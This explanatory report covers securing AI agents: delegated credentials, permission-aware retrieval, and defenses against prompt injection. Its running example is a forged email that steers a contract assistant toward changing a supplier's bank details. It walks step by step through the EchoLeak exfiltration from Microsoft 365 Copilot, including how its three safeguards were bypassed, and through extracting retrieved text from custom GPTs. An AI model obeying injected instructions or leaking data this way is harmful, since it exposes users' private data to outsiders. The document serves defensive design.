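The outer layer of the `act` field (the actor claim) identifies the program using the token now, and the inner layer identifies the program that acted before it. If the payments agent had asked for an impersonation token, the token would have no `act` field and would identify only Alice to the bank interface.

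Under RFC 8693, the bank interface may base its decision on Alice and the payments agent, but it must treat the earlier actors as information only. It could therefore log the contract assistant's part in the payment, but it couldn't use this field to refuse payments that began with that assistant. The token also has room for only one subject. Infosys points out that an agent may act for several people in a single task, so an assistant that processed invoices for three clerks would need to keep three sets of tokens apart.

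### Passing on less authority at each step

A record of the chain is useful after a fraud. To prevent one, the authority should also shrink as it passes from one program to the next:

$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i \cap P_{i+1}$

Here $A_i$ is the current program's authority for the task, and $P_{i+1}$ is what the next program's own permissions allow. For an invoice of €8,400, the steps could look like this.

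| Stage | Authority |
|---|---|
| Alice's own permissions | Read all contracts, change any supplier's bank details, release payments up to €50,000 |
| Contract assistant, for this task | Read this supplier's contract and invoice, and have the invoice paid to the account on file |
| Payments agent, for this task | Pay €8,400 for this invoice to the account on file |
| Order to the bank interface | One transfer of €8,400 to that account within two minutes |

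The forged email would now fail. The assistant might still produce a tool call to change the account number, but the authority for this task doesn't include such a change. The payments agent can't pay a new account either.

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee this result, because it lets a program request a narrower scope but doesn't require the new token to have one. The authorization server's policy determines what the token allows. Something also has to turn Alice's instruction, "check this invoice and pay it", into the limits in the table. If the model writes the limits after reading the email, the attacker can influence them as well as the tool call. The firm would have to set them before the model reads the email, perhaps through a form in which Alice selects the invoice and the software fills in the supplier and account from the firm's own records.

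### The specifications that carry these limits

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, names several specifications that could help agents use narrower and safer credentials. Some are finished, and others are still changing.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects against the use of stolen tokens. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the client signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. Someone who copied the token from a log file couldn't produce that signature. But an attacker who controls the assistant's machine might be able to use its private key, and a hijacked assistant would sign the harmful request itself.

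Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) replace a broad scope such as "payments" with a structured description of what the client wants to do. For Alice's invoice, it might contain:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["release"],
  "invoice": "4471",
  "amount": "8400.00 EUR",
  "account": "account on file"
}
```

The login service can show these details to Alice and put them in the token. The payment system must then check that the payment matches them. RAR gives organisations a standard place for such details, but each organisation or industry must still define what "supplier_payment" means and which fields it needs.

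Transaction Tokens carry the context of one request through a chain of services in the same organisation. A token service signs the details near the start of the chain, and the later services pass them on. In the example, the bank interface would compare the amount and account in the payments agent's order with the signed values. If an attacker had taken over the payments agent, it couldn't change the account without creating a mismatch. But if the assistant had supplied the attacker's account before the token service signed the details, the order would match the signed values even though the account was wrong.

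WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, deals with programs that run in different clouds or organisations. A SPIFFE name that one company issues means little to another until the two agree on how to recognise and trust each other's programs. WIMSE develops common ways to present and check these identities across systems.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant carries a user's login across a similar boundary. Suppose the assistant needs an outside accounting service that trusts the firm's login service. The login service gives the assistant a signed assertion about Alice, addressed to the accounting company's authorization server. That server checks the assertion and issues its own access token. Alice doesn't see another approval page, but the firm's administrators have to decide in advance which agents may make such connections.

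AuthZEN's Authorization API standardises the requests and responses between policy enforcement points and policy decision points. The payment system could query an external policy engine about whether Alice's assistant may perform an action on a certain record, adding context such as the amount, and the engine would return a decision. Because the API is standardised, the payment system and policy engine can come from different vendors. The request can also include the origin of the account number, if other software supplies it.

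| Specification | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Obtain a new token and record who is acting for whom | Finished, RFC 8693 (2020) |
| DPoP | Tie a token to a key that the client holds | Finished, RFC 9449 (2023) |
| RAR | Describe a permission in detail | Finished, RFC 9396 (2023) |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | Ask an external policy engine for a decision | Finished OpenID specification |
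| Transaction Tokens | Carry the context of a request through several services | Draft; still under development in August, according to NIST |
| WIMSE | Identify programs across different systems | Drafts; "emerging" in August, according to NIST |
| Identity assertion grant | Use a company login to obtain a token from another service | Draft; "emerging" in August, according to NIST |

A firm could therefore build much of the example now with finished standards, but it would have to check that its products support them, including resource indicators.

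### Old habits and approval fatigue

Fisher and Galluzzo's main complaint is that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes. The post draws on the public comments and on conversations with people in the industry, but gives no figures for how common each mistake is.

People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted. Fisher and Galluzzo consider this unacceptable in any setting and particularly harmful for payments and health records, where organisations may need to prove who did what. In a company, an agent can have a separate account. The problem is harder to solve for consumers' agents, since an online shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may be unable to recognise them. The FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards group, has begun developing agent credentials tied to users, but the work is at an early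 stage.

Developers also give agents API keys that last for months, often because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, and keys turn up in configuration files and logs. Thakker recommends a proxy that obtains a short-lived credential and attaches it to each request, so that the agent never holds a secret. But he warns that a proxy that does this for every request becomes a confused deputy. The proxy needs its own limits on which agent may contact which service.

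Broad permissions remain common even where organisations have adopted OAuth. Fisher and Galluzzo think agents will make this worse because they work quickly and can try many routes to a goal. An agent might find a forgotten credential and use it to reach data outside its assignment. Agents on employees' laptops also often run under the employee's local account, with all of the employee's access. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running these agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, and restricting what they can reach from the start.

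The paper warns that consent fatigue can weaken human approval, which many organisations hope will catch whatever these measures miss. People who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. Attackers already exploit this by sending an employee login prompts until she accepts one. An agent that asks Alice to approve every document search could train her to approve a change of bank details just as quickly. Her approvals would also leave a misleading record, suggesting decisions she never really made.

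US officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argues that a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have the staff for this and would rely more on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

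The two positions are easier to reconcile if approval depends on the action. Thakker would let an infrastructure agent propose a change but require the same review as for a human engineer's change before anyone applies it. SpruceID adds that a request for more permission should contain everything the approver needs to understand it. For Alice, that would mean the old and new account numbers, the email that prompted the change, and a way to check with the supplier. Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions at the start. This reduces the number of requests, but an agent that learns something new halfway through may need to leave the plan, and then someone has to decide again.

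### Whether identity settles authority

Fisher and Galluzzo call current identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols. Several readers objected in comments on NIST's post that such a foundation leaves out the hardest decision. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies asked how a system establishes authority for a particular consequential action after it has identified the agent and granted it access. He proposed blocking the action if the system can't establish that authority. Another reader observed that an agent may change tools, data sources or plans after receiving permission, so its work can move away from what the user wanted while every authorization remains valid.

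Some of the commenters sell competing products, and blog comments are weak evidence about what works in practice. But the bank-details fraud supports their argument, since every identity and permission in it was valid. NIST doesn't claim that identity is sufficient, and its tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt. NIST and the commenters disagree mainly about how much existing standards can contribute to the decision that remains after identity and permissions are checked.

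RAR and Transaction Tokens help a good deal if reliable software sets the details before the model reads hostile text. An attacker can do almost nothing with a token for one payment of €8,400 to the account on file. The mechanisms help less when Alice's task is to update supplier records, because the new account number must then come from an outside source. RAR could show her the number, which is better than asking her for permission to "change bank details", but she would still have to phone the supplier to find out whether it was genuine.

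Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), the last of the standards in the concept paper, can turn that phone call into a condition. It represents an organisation's policies as a graph of users, objects, their attributes and policy classes. A permission has the form

$(a_u, ops, a_o)$

and means that users with attribute $a_u$ may perform the operations $ops$ on objects with attribute $a_o$. If an object falls under several policy classes, each of them has to allow the request. The firm could place every supplier account under one policy for job roles and another for verification. The job-role policy would let the payments agent pay suppliers. The verification policy would allow payments only to accounts that finance staff had marked as confirmed by phone. A forged account would lack that mark, and the payment would fail even though the agent's identity and role were correct.

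NGAC can also change permissions in response to events, which Booth and colleagues list as one reason it suits agents. For example, when the assistant opens an email from outside the firm, a rule could block that instance from changing bank details until it finishes the task. This would implement NCC Group's idea of removing tools based on the data in the prompt.

However, it needs the same origin labels, including for text saved in the document store months ago. Those labels fall under the project's fifth area of interest, but the NCCoE would have to examine retrieval closely to produce them, and the concept paper excluded RAG from the project.

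## Who may read retrieved documents: French and OWASP guidance

The NCCoE left retrieval out of its project on agent identity, but two older documents deal with it directly. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, makes 35 recommendations in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024). *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* is an entry in a list of common risks maintained by OWASP, a community of security specialists.

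Retrieval can expose documents even without an attacker. A contract store usually keeps a list of permitted readers for each file. A retrieval system copies the text of those files into its own index, but not the lists, unless a developer copies them too. The contract assistant may then answer an employee's question with a passage from a contract she isn't allowed to open.

### Permissions on the way to the prompt

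A retrieval system can lose a document's permissions at any of seven steps.

1. Ingest: a program called a connector reads every contract in the store. It needs an account that can open all of them, so the store checks the connector's permissions and not those of the people who will later ask questions. The connector has to fetch each contract's list of readers along with the text.
2. Split: each passage needs a copy of its contract's list. The firm could set stricter permissions for passages about prices, but the store has no such rules to copy, so someone would have to write them.
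3. Embed: a passage's list of numbers, called its embedding, contains no permissions. If another company runs the model that computes it, that company also receives the text.
4. Index: a vector database stores the embeddings, usually with the text and some extra fields. The permissions survive only if one of those fields holds them.
5. Search: the similarity between a question and a passage is the same whoever asks.
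6. Filter: the system removes passages that the user may not read. It can do this only if the assistant passes on the user's identity instead of searching under its own account. Some systems filter before or during the search.
7. Prompt: once a passage is in the prompt, the model has no reliable way to use it while keeping it from the user.

Experiments suggest that telling a model to keep restricted passages secret is not a safe substitute for filtering them out. In 2024, Zhenting Qi and colleagues tested 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers had added documents. They asked each one to repeat the text it had retrieved, and all 25 disclosed some of it within two queries. With 100 queries, they extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word (roughly 32,000 words), and 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words (roughly 47,000 words). The lower percentage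 for the collection reflects its larger size, not better protection.

Newer models may refuse such requests more often, but OWASP still advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", as quoted in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from the security software company Invicti. Hidden context means anything in the prompt that the user isn't supposed to see, including retrieved text. The system therefore has to finish checking permissions before it assembles the prompt.

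### What ANSSI recommends

ANSSI dated the first version of its guide 29 April 2024. The French original prevails if the English courtesy translation differs from it. The guide often uses "must", but like other agency guidance it is advisory. The recommendations leave out personal data and business secrecy, which ANSSI considers outside its expertise.

In R8, its central recommendation on access, ANSSI tells organisations to decide during design how they will "manage the need to know". It distinguishes three kinds of data.

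- For training data, "it is not possible to manage user access rights", because of the way neural networks are built.
- For additional data that a system fetches while in use, such as retrieved passages, an organisation can manage access rights if its storage tools support them.
- User data, meaning questions and answers, may be sensitive too, and some organisations use it to retrain the model.

ANSSI advises assuming that anyone who can use a trained model could obtain its training data. Its recommendation R18 therefore strongly recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately access. If Alice may read only some of the firm's contracts, a model trained on all of them is unsuitable for her. This gives the firm a strong reason to retrieve its contracts instead of training a model on them. Retraining can reintroduce the problem, for instance if the new training data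 includes the finance director's questions about a secret plan to drop a supplier. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to reconsider access rights each time they retrain.

ANSSI's recommendation R7 calls for a map of all the data sets in the system, including the vector database, users' questions and the model's answers. R26 covers connections to other business applications and states that "the authorisation of access to the resource must also be checked". It doesn't specify whose authorisation, so a connector with permission to read every contract would pass the check even if the user did not have that permission. ANSSI says elsewhere that the system's responses must respect users' access restrictions, so a builder following both passages should check the user's rights as well as the connector's.

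The guide is more specific about logging. R29 lists users' questions, requests for additional data, output filter activity and final responses among the things to log. ANSSI also wants the logs to distinguish the user's question from the data the system sent to the model. An investigator could then find out which passages Alice's question brought into the prompt. NIST's AU-2 permits such logging but does not require it.

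Two ANSSI recommendations apply to commercial AI tools. In R34, ANSSI tells organisations never to put sensitive data, which includes contractual data, into generative AI services on the public internet. The reasoning would also apply to sending contracts to a public embedding service, though the guide doesn't mention this case. In R35, ANSSI recommends reviewing a tool's access rights as soon as the organisation activates it and then regularly, for example monthly, because a product update could change them.

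The contract assistant would break the guide's rules on actions even if it filtered its documents well. Under R9, an AI system must not be able to carry out critical actions, such as banking transactions, automatically. R27 strongly recommends limiting or prohibiting automated actions triggered by uncontrolled inputs such as emails. ANSSI would therefore want a person to approve the assistant's payments.

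### What OWASP recommends

OWASP's main example of the access problem is a database shared by several groups, where one group's question may retrieve another group's passages and disclose business information. OWASP recommends "fine-grained access controls and permission-aware vector and embedding stores", with strict partitions between each group's data. It also recommends tagging and classifying data to control access, reviewing data sets after combining them, and keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

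The entry does not define "permission-aware." The term could apply to a database that searches every passage and then discards the forbidden ones, or to one that never searches the forbidden passages. A buyer would have to ask the vendor which method its product uses.

The entry comes from the 2025 edition of the list, which OWASP (2024) released on 17 November 2024. A newer edition from OWASP (2026) is dated 3 August 2026. According to Invicti, the subject is now numbered LLM09:2026 and its scope is unchanged. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, describes the entry as covering RAG, AI memory and semantic search. In March, OWASP (2026) also published a guide to generative AI data security that covers data from training sets to prompts and outputs.

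The fall from eighth place to ninth is weak evidence about the risk. A community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and Invicti reports that the rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. If an internal assistant shows an employee a contract she shouldn't see, the firm will probably correct the setting without reporting the incident to a public database.

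The two documents leave several design decisions to the builder.

| Question | ANSSI, 2024 | OWASP, LLM08:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should access depend on the user? | Yes; plan it during design | Yes; use permission-aware stores |
| Should filtering come before or after the search? | Not covered | Not covered |
| How soon must a withdrawn permission take effect? | Regular reviews of a tool's rights; no time limit for passages | Not covered |
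| Who may see saved answers and memories? | Treats questions and answers as possibly sensitive; no rule for reuse | Warns of leaks between users of a shared database; caches not covered |
| What if permitted facts reveal a forbidden one? | Responses must respect restrictions; no method | Review and classify combined data |
| Can someone recover text from embeddings? | Not covered | Names the risk; no specific control |

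### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose Alice may read 500 of the contract assistant's 10,000 passages. The assistant searches all of them, takes the ten best matches and removes those that she may not read. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each match has a 5% chance of being readable. The average number left is

$10 \times \frac{500}{10000} = 0.5$

and the probability that none is left is

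$P(0) = \binom{9500}{10} \Big/ \binom{10000}{10} \approx 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$

About 60% of searches would therefore give the model no passages, even if one of Alice's 500 contained the answer. The model might then tell her that the contracts have no such clause, and she could not tell that the search had failed.

The usual fix is to fetch more matches before filtering. The assistant must fetch 200 matches to get ten readable ones on average, and about 310 to get at least ten in 95% of searches. For a colleague who may read only 50 passages, it must fetch 2,000 matches, a fifth of the whole store, to get ten readable ones on average.

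In practice, permission and relevance are usually related. Alice mostly asks about suppliers she works with, so more of her matches will be readable than the calculation predicts. Results are worse when a user asks about matters outside her job, and they can also reveal restricted information. If a search about ending a supplier's contract returns two passages instead of ten, the user can infer that eight of the ten best matches were passages she may not read. She doesn't learn what they say, but the existence of a plan to end the contract may itself be secret. SC Media mentions a similar risk in databases shared by several customers, where attackers may infer information about other customers' documents despite authentication.

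Response times can leak the same information if the assistant has to search again whenever too few passages remain after filtering. ANSSI recommends protecting AI systems against timing attacks and omitting prediction scores and other details of the model's workings from responses. For retrieval, this would mean hiding similarity scores and never telling users how many passages the filter removed.

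Filtering before the search avoids the empty results. The database searches only the 500 passages Alice may read and returns the ten closest matches. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing a question with all 500 passages takes 500,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a millisecond. The search is also exact, so it can't miss a closer match among those passages.

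In a store with 100 million passages, a user who may read 5% of them can read five million, and comparing a question with every one of those would take five billion multiplications. Large databases therefore use approximate indexes. A common kind links each passage to a few dozen similar ones, and the search follows the links towards better matches. But if each passage has 32 links and the user may read only 5% of the passages, an average of just 1.6 links lead to a passage the user may read. A search restricted to those links can stop before it reaches the best passages. A search that also passes through forbidden passages, without returning them, is more accurate but has to make many more comparisons.

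Better indexes can make filtered search considerably faster. In 2024, Liana Patel and colleagues presented ACORN, an index with extra links so that enough remain after filtering. At equal accuracy, it handled between 2 and 1,000 times as many queries per second as earlier methods. The team tested its own design, and the wide range shows that the gain depends heavily on the data and the filter. A firm with a very large document store should measure speed and accuracy with its own permissions, including those of employees who may read very little.

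The partitions OWASP recommends also filter before the search. Each group gets a separate index, so a mistake in a filter can't return another group's passages. This suits a software company whose customers share no documents, but within one firm, permissions overlap. If four departments may read each passage, the contract assistant must store 40,000 copies instead of 10,000, and each question from an employee in twelve groups requires twelve searches.

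The contract assistant is small enough that the firm has little reason to rely on filtering after the search, but a second check at that point is still useful because permissions change.

### Permissions that change after indexing

A filter inside the vector database normally uses copies of the permissions. Suppose the firm updates these copies every night and withdraws Alice's access to a contract at nine in the morning. The contract store blocks her immediately, but the assistant can quote the contract to her until that night's update. With an update every $T$ hours, a withdrawn permission can keep working in the assistant for up to $T$ hours, or $T/2$ on average if withdrawals happen at random times. The monthly review in ANSSI's R35 concerns the settings of an AI tool and would be far too slow for catching withdrawn permissions.

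Storing the names of permitted groups in the index, instead of individual users, avoids part of the delay. When Alice asks a question, the system looks up her current groups, so her removal from the purchasing group takes effect at once. Changes to a contract's list of permitted groups, and deletions of the contract itself, take effect only at the next index update. Until then, the assistant may keep quoting a contract that no longer exists in the store.

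A second check after the search closes most of this gap. The assistant queries the contract store to confirm that Alice may still read each of the ten passages, and replaces any she may not. This takes only ten small requests per question, but the store must be able to check Alice's permissions, not just those of the assistant's account. A token obtained through token exchange could carry her identity. If the store doesn't respond, the assistant should leave the passage out.

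New permissions still take effect late, because the search won't find a passage that the index marks as forbidden. That is a much smaller problem, since Alice can open the contract directly in the meantime. In a long conversation, a passage that Alice was allowed to read in the morning stays in the prompt after the firm withdraws her access, unless the software rechecks earlier passages or starts a new conversation.

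### Saved answers and memories

Some systems save answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose the finance director asks what the firm pays its packaging supplier, and Alice asks nearly the same question an hour later. The system shows Alice the director's cached answer without searching the contracts, so the permission filter never runs. An agent's long-term memory can cause the same leak if it contains a summary of restricted passages and serves several users.

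To prevent this, the system can save the identifiers of the source passages with each answer or memory. Only someone who may read all of the sources should see the result:

$R(a) = R(p_1) \cap R(p_2) \cap \dots \cap R(p_n)$

Here $R(a)$ is the set of people who may see the answer, and $R(p_i)$ is the set who may read passage $i$. The system should recalculate $R(a)$ each time it reuses a saved answer, because permissions may have changed since it saved the answer.

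The rule can be very restrictive. If each of ten passages is open to a random half of a firm's 1,000 employees, on average only about one employee can read all ten. Real permissions overlap more than that, but a memory built from many documents may still be unavailable to most of the people it was meant to help. The firm could instead give each user a separate cache and memory, which is simpler and safer but loses much of the saving from a shared cache.

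### Recovering text from embeddings

Embedding inversion is an attack that reconstructs text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. A firm that keeps its contracts on its own servers but lets an outside company store the embeddings could therefore still expose what the contracts say. OWASP warns that the attack can recover "significant amounts of source information" and cites two research papers. One of them, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* by Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan (2020), reports recovering between 50% and 70% of the words in sentences from the embeddings that popular models produced.

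John Morris and colleagues obtained much better results in 2023. Their program guessed the text, computed the guess's embedding, used its difference from the stolen embedding to correct the guess, and repeated the process. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts, roughly a sentence or two each, exactly. The team also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

For the attack, the researchers needed to compute embeddings with the same model that had produced the stolen ones, and they recovered longer texts exactly much less often than shorter ones. A contract passage is often several hundred tokens long, but an attacker doesn't need every word if the reconstruction includes the supplier's name and the price.

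A firm should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the contracts they come from, including in backups and test copies. ANSSI says that a model inherits the sensitivity of its training data. The same principle makes sense for embeddings, although the guide doesn't extend it to them. Many vector databases also store the passages next to the embeddings, so a thief who copies such a database can read the text directly.

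### Permitted facts and forbidden answers

A system can correctly check a user's permission to read every passage and still reveal information that the user isn't allowed to know. Suppose one document shows that the firm buys 120,000 boxes a year from its packaging supplier, and another shows that the annual bill is €540,000. Alice may read both, but only the purchasing department may know the price per box. When she asks what a box costs, the assistant retrieves the two documents, divides the bill by the number of boxes and answers €4.50.

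Security specialists call this the aggregation problem, and it is older than language models. Alice could have done the division herself if she had known about both documents. The assistant makes this much easier because it finds the documents and does the calculation for anyone who asks. Neither filtering before the search nor the rule for saved answers would prevent this, since she has permission to read every source.

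ANSSI's requirement covers this case in principle, because it applies to the responses as well as the documents. R25 of the guide also recommends filtering sensitive information out of responses. A filter could look for the restricted price, but it would block harmless sentences that contain €4.50 and miss an answer of "€4,500 per thousand". The review of combined data that OWASP recommends could find the problem if a reviewer happened to compare the two documents, but 10,000 passages form almost 50 million pairs.

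The firm would have to write rules for categories of information instead. For example, it could keep a supplier's quantities and total costs from appearing in the same prompt unless the user works in purchasing. Banks and consultancies use a similar approach, known as a Chinese wall, to keep employees who have seen one client's files away from a competitor's. The rule would need to cover the whole conversation and any saved memories. Even then, Alice could ask for the quantity on Monday and the bill on Tuesday, unless the system tracked what it had shown her. It may be simpler to restrict the annual bill as tightly as the price, though some people who need the bill for budgeting would lose access.

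## What retrieved text may cause: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Permission filtering controls which passages reach a prompt, but not what those passages can make a model do. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found and named in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Before Microsoft repaired the flaw, an outsider could have stolen private data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it.

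### How the data could leave

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read the emails and files its user could open. The attacker had no account in the organisation and could not question Copilot directly. The data would have moved in four steps.

1. The attacker sends the employee an email that contains instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Its search retrieves the email along with internal material, and all of it enters the same prompt.
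3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes private data into a web address in its answer.
4. The application displays the answer and automatically requests content from that address. The request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had three safeguards along this path: a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites the application could load content from. Aim Security's researchers got past all three. The safeguards checked for suspicious text, links or addresses, but none enforced a rule that an answer influenced by an outsider's email must not send internal data out of the organisation.

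Accounts differ on how much an attacker could have taken. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* mentions information from the user's earlier chats, while Reddy and Gujral also include internal files. Aim Security's statement refers to the most sensitive data in the model's current context, which is whatever the prompt contained at the time.

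### Rating and repair

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both companies made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no patch to test or install.

The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores assume that an attacker needs no privileges and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. Most of the difference comes from Microsoft's assumption that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component into something under separate protection. The scoring system predates language models, and it is not obvious how this criterion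 applies when the email and the private files are in one prompt.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Three days after the disclosure, the US cyber security agency CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none". Microsoft stated that no bad actors had reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders had little means of checking these reports, because the service and most of its records belong to Microsoft.

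Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His description seems more accurate, since researchers had demonstrated similar leaks before. However, many of those required the user to click a link, which EchoLeak did not.

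### Why read permissions did not help

The employee was entitled to read her own mailbox, including the attacker's email, as well as the internal files and her earlier chats. A filter that checked every passage against her permissions would have correctly let all of them through. It would not have stopped the attacker, who had no permission to read the files or chats, because he never asked to read them.

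Aim Security's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This argument assigns the email its own privilege level, separate from that of the employee who received it. Ordinary file permissions do not include such a level, because they specify who may open a document and are designed on the assumption that the document does nothing afterwards.

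Reddy and Gujral map each step of the attack to controls in SP 800-53. They assign the retrieval of the email to AC-6 (least privilege) and the outgoing request mainly to AC-4 (information flow). The AC-4 mapping is more convincing because Copilot needed access to the mailbox to do its job, so an assessor could find AC-6 fully satisfied.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the same danger. A system is exposed if it can access private data, read text that an attacker may have written, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. The combination also occurs in other companies' products. According to The Decoder, a manipulated calendar entry caused Google's Gemini to leak data, and hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research feature.

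Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations. That removes the untrusted text, but an assistant that ignores outside email can't summarise a supplier's complaint. The contract assistant could hardly work without reading what suppliers send, so it needs a rule that lets it read such text while limiting what the text can cause.

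### Two labels and one rule

Information flow control, developed in the 1970s, attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs copy, combine and transform it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI agents, using two labels. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list everyone who may read the data.

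Suppose a model produces a text $z$ from two inputs, $x$ and $y$. Writing $I$ for trustworthiness and $R$ for the set of permitted readers:

$I(z) = \text{trusted}$ only if $I(x) = \text{trusted}$ and $I(y) = \text{trusted}$

$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole output untrusted. The second line applies the rule for saved answers to everything the model writes. Both lines are deliberately cautious because nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a given output sentence. The list of readers also stays attached to paraphrases that a text filter would miss, such as "a fifth more expensive" for a competitor's price.

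The labels support a rule that data derived from untrusted text may not trigger a sensitive action or carry confidential data out. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) express this rule as two tests that software applies to each tool call.

- Trusted action: the model wrote the call from a prompt that contains only trusted data, and every argument that matters is trusted too.
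- Permitted flow: everyone who would receive the data may already read it. For data $d$ and a set of recipients $S$, this means $S \subseteq R(d)$.

A tool that changes something has to pass the first test, while a tool that sends data needs to pass only one of the two. An employee can therefore ask the assistant to send a confidential document to an outside lawyer if no untrusted text has entered the prompt. Once untrusted text has entered, the assistant can send data only to people who were already allowed to see it.

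In EchoLeak, the outgoing request would have failed both tests. It would have failed the first because the attacker's email came from outside and made the prompt untrusted, and the second because the attacker was not permitted to read the employee's files. The main advantage of these tests over a classifier is that their result doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the email.

Kolluri and colleagues check tool calls, but Copilot leaked private data when it displayed an answer. A firm that labelled everything correctly but checked only the model's tool calls would have missed the leak. To catch it, the software has to treat anything that contacts an outside server as a tool that sends data, including the program that displays answers.

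### The supplier's email under the rule

For the contract assistant, the firm might assign these labels:

| Text | Trustworthiness | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Passages from this supplier's contract | Trusted | Finance staff and this supplier |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Finance staff and this supplier |
| Passages from a competitor's contract | Trusted | Finance staff and the competitor |

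Alice asks the assistant to check the invoice and pay it. The prompt is still trusted after the assistant retrieves the supplier's contract, but becomes untrusted once the assistant opens the email. When the model writes a call to change the bank details, the call fails the trusted action test. The software refuses the call or refers it to a person, which stops the fraud even if nobody recognises the email as a forgery.

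The assistant may still reply to the supplier, because the supplier is allowed to read everything in the prompt. If the assistant has also retrieved the competitor's contract, only the finance staff are allowed to read everything in the prompt. The software then blocks the reply, so the supplier can no longer obtain the competitor's prices by asking for them in an email.

The rule also blocks some legitimate work. Releasing a payment is a sensitive action, so once the assistant has opened the email, it can't pay the invoice even to the account on file. A firm that deployed the rule in this form would soon accumulate refused payments, and its staff would be tempted to switch the rule off.

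A better design keeps the email out of the prompt that plans the work. The software stores the email under a name such as `email_1`, and the planning model receives only the name, so the prompt stays trusted and the payment to the account on file can go ahead. The amount is still untrusted because it comes from an invoice that the supplier wrote. Before the software treats it as trusted, either Alice confirms it or conventional software compares it with the firm's own purchase order. Costa and colleagues call this deliberate change of label from untrusted to trusted an endorsement.

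A supplier's genuine notice of a new account gets the same labels as the forged one, so someone in finance still has to phone the supplier and then endorse the account number.

The firm also has to choose the initial labels carefully. Suppliers often draft part of a contract, so marking every contract as trusted means relying on whoever reviewed each one before it was signed.

### CaMeL: a plan that the email cannot change

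CaMeL, presented by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, builds these ideas into an agent with two language models. One sees the user's request and writes a short program containing the whole plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The other model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison had proposed dividing the work between two models in this way in 2023, as the Dual LLM pattern.

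If Alice asks the contract assistant to update the supplier's account from the latest email, the plan might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(supplier)
account = extract(email, "account number")
change_bank_details(supplier, account)
```

If she only asks it to pay an invoice, the plan has no third line, and nothing in the email can add one. This protects the control flow (the sequence of actions), but an attacker can still choose the number that ends up in `account`, so the data flow needs separate protection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that CaMeL provides this by tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter checks these tags before each call. The firm could write a policy that lets `change_bank_details` accept only account numbers whose sources include a confirmation from finance.

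The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks in banking, travel, messaging and general work, with hundreds of test cases that combine a task with an injection. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to the tools that a task seems to need, marking untrusted text in the prompt, and repeating the user's instructions after it.

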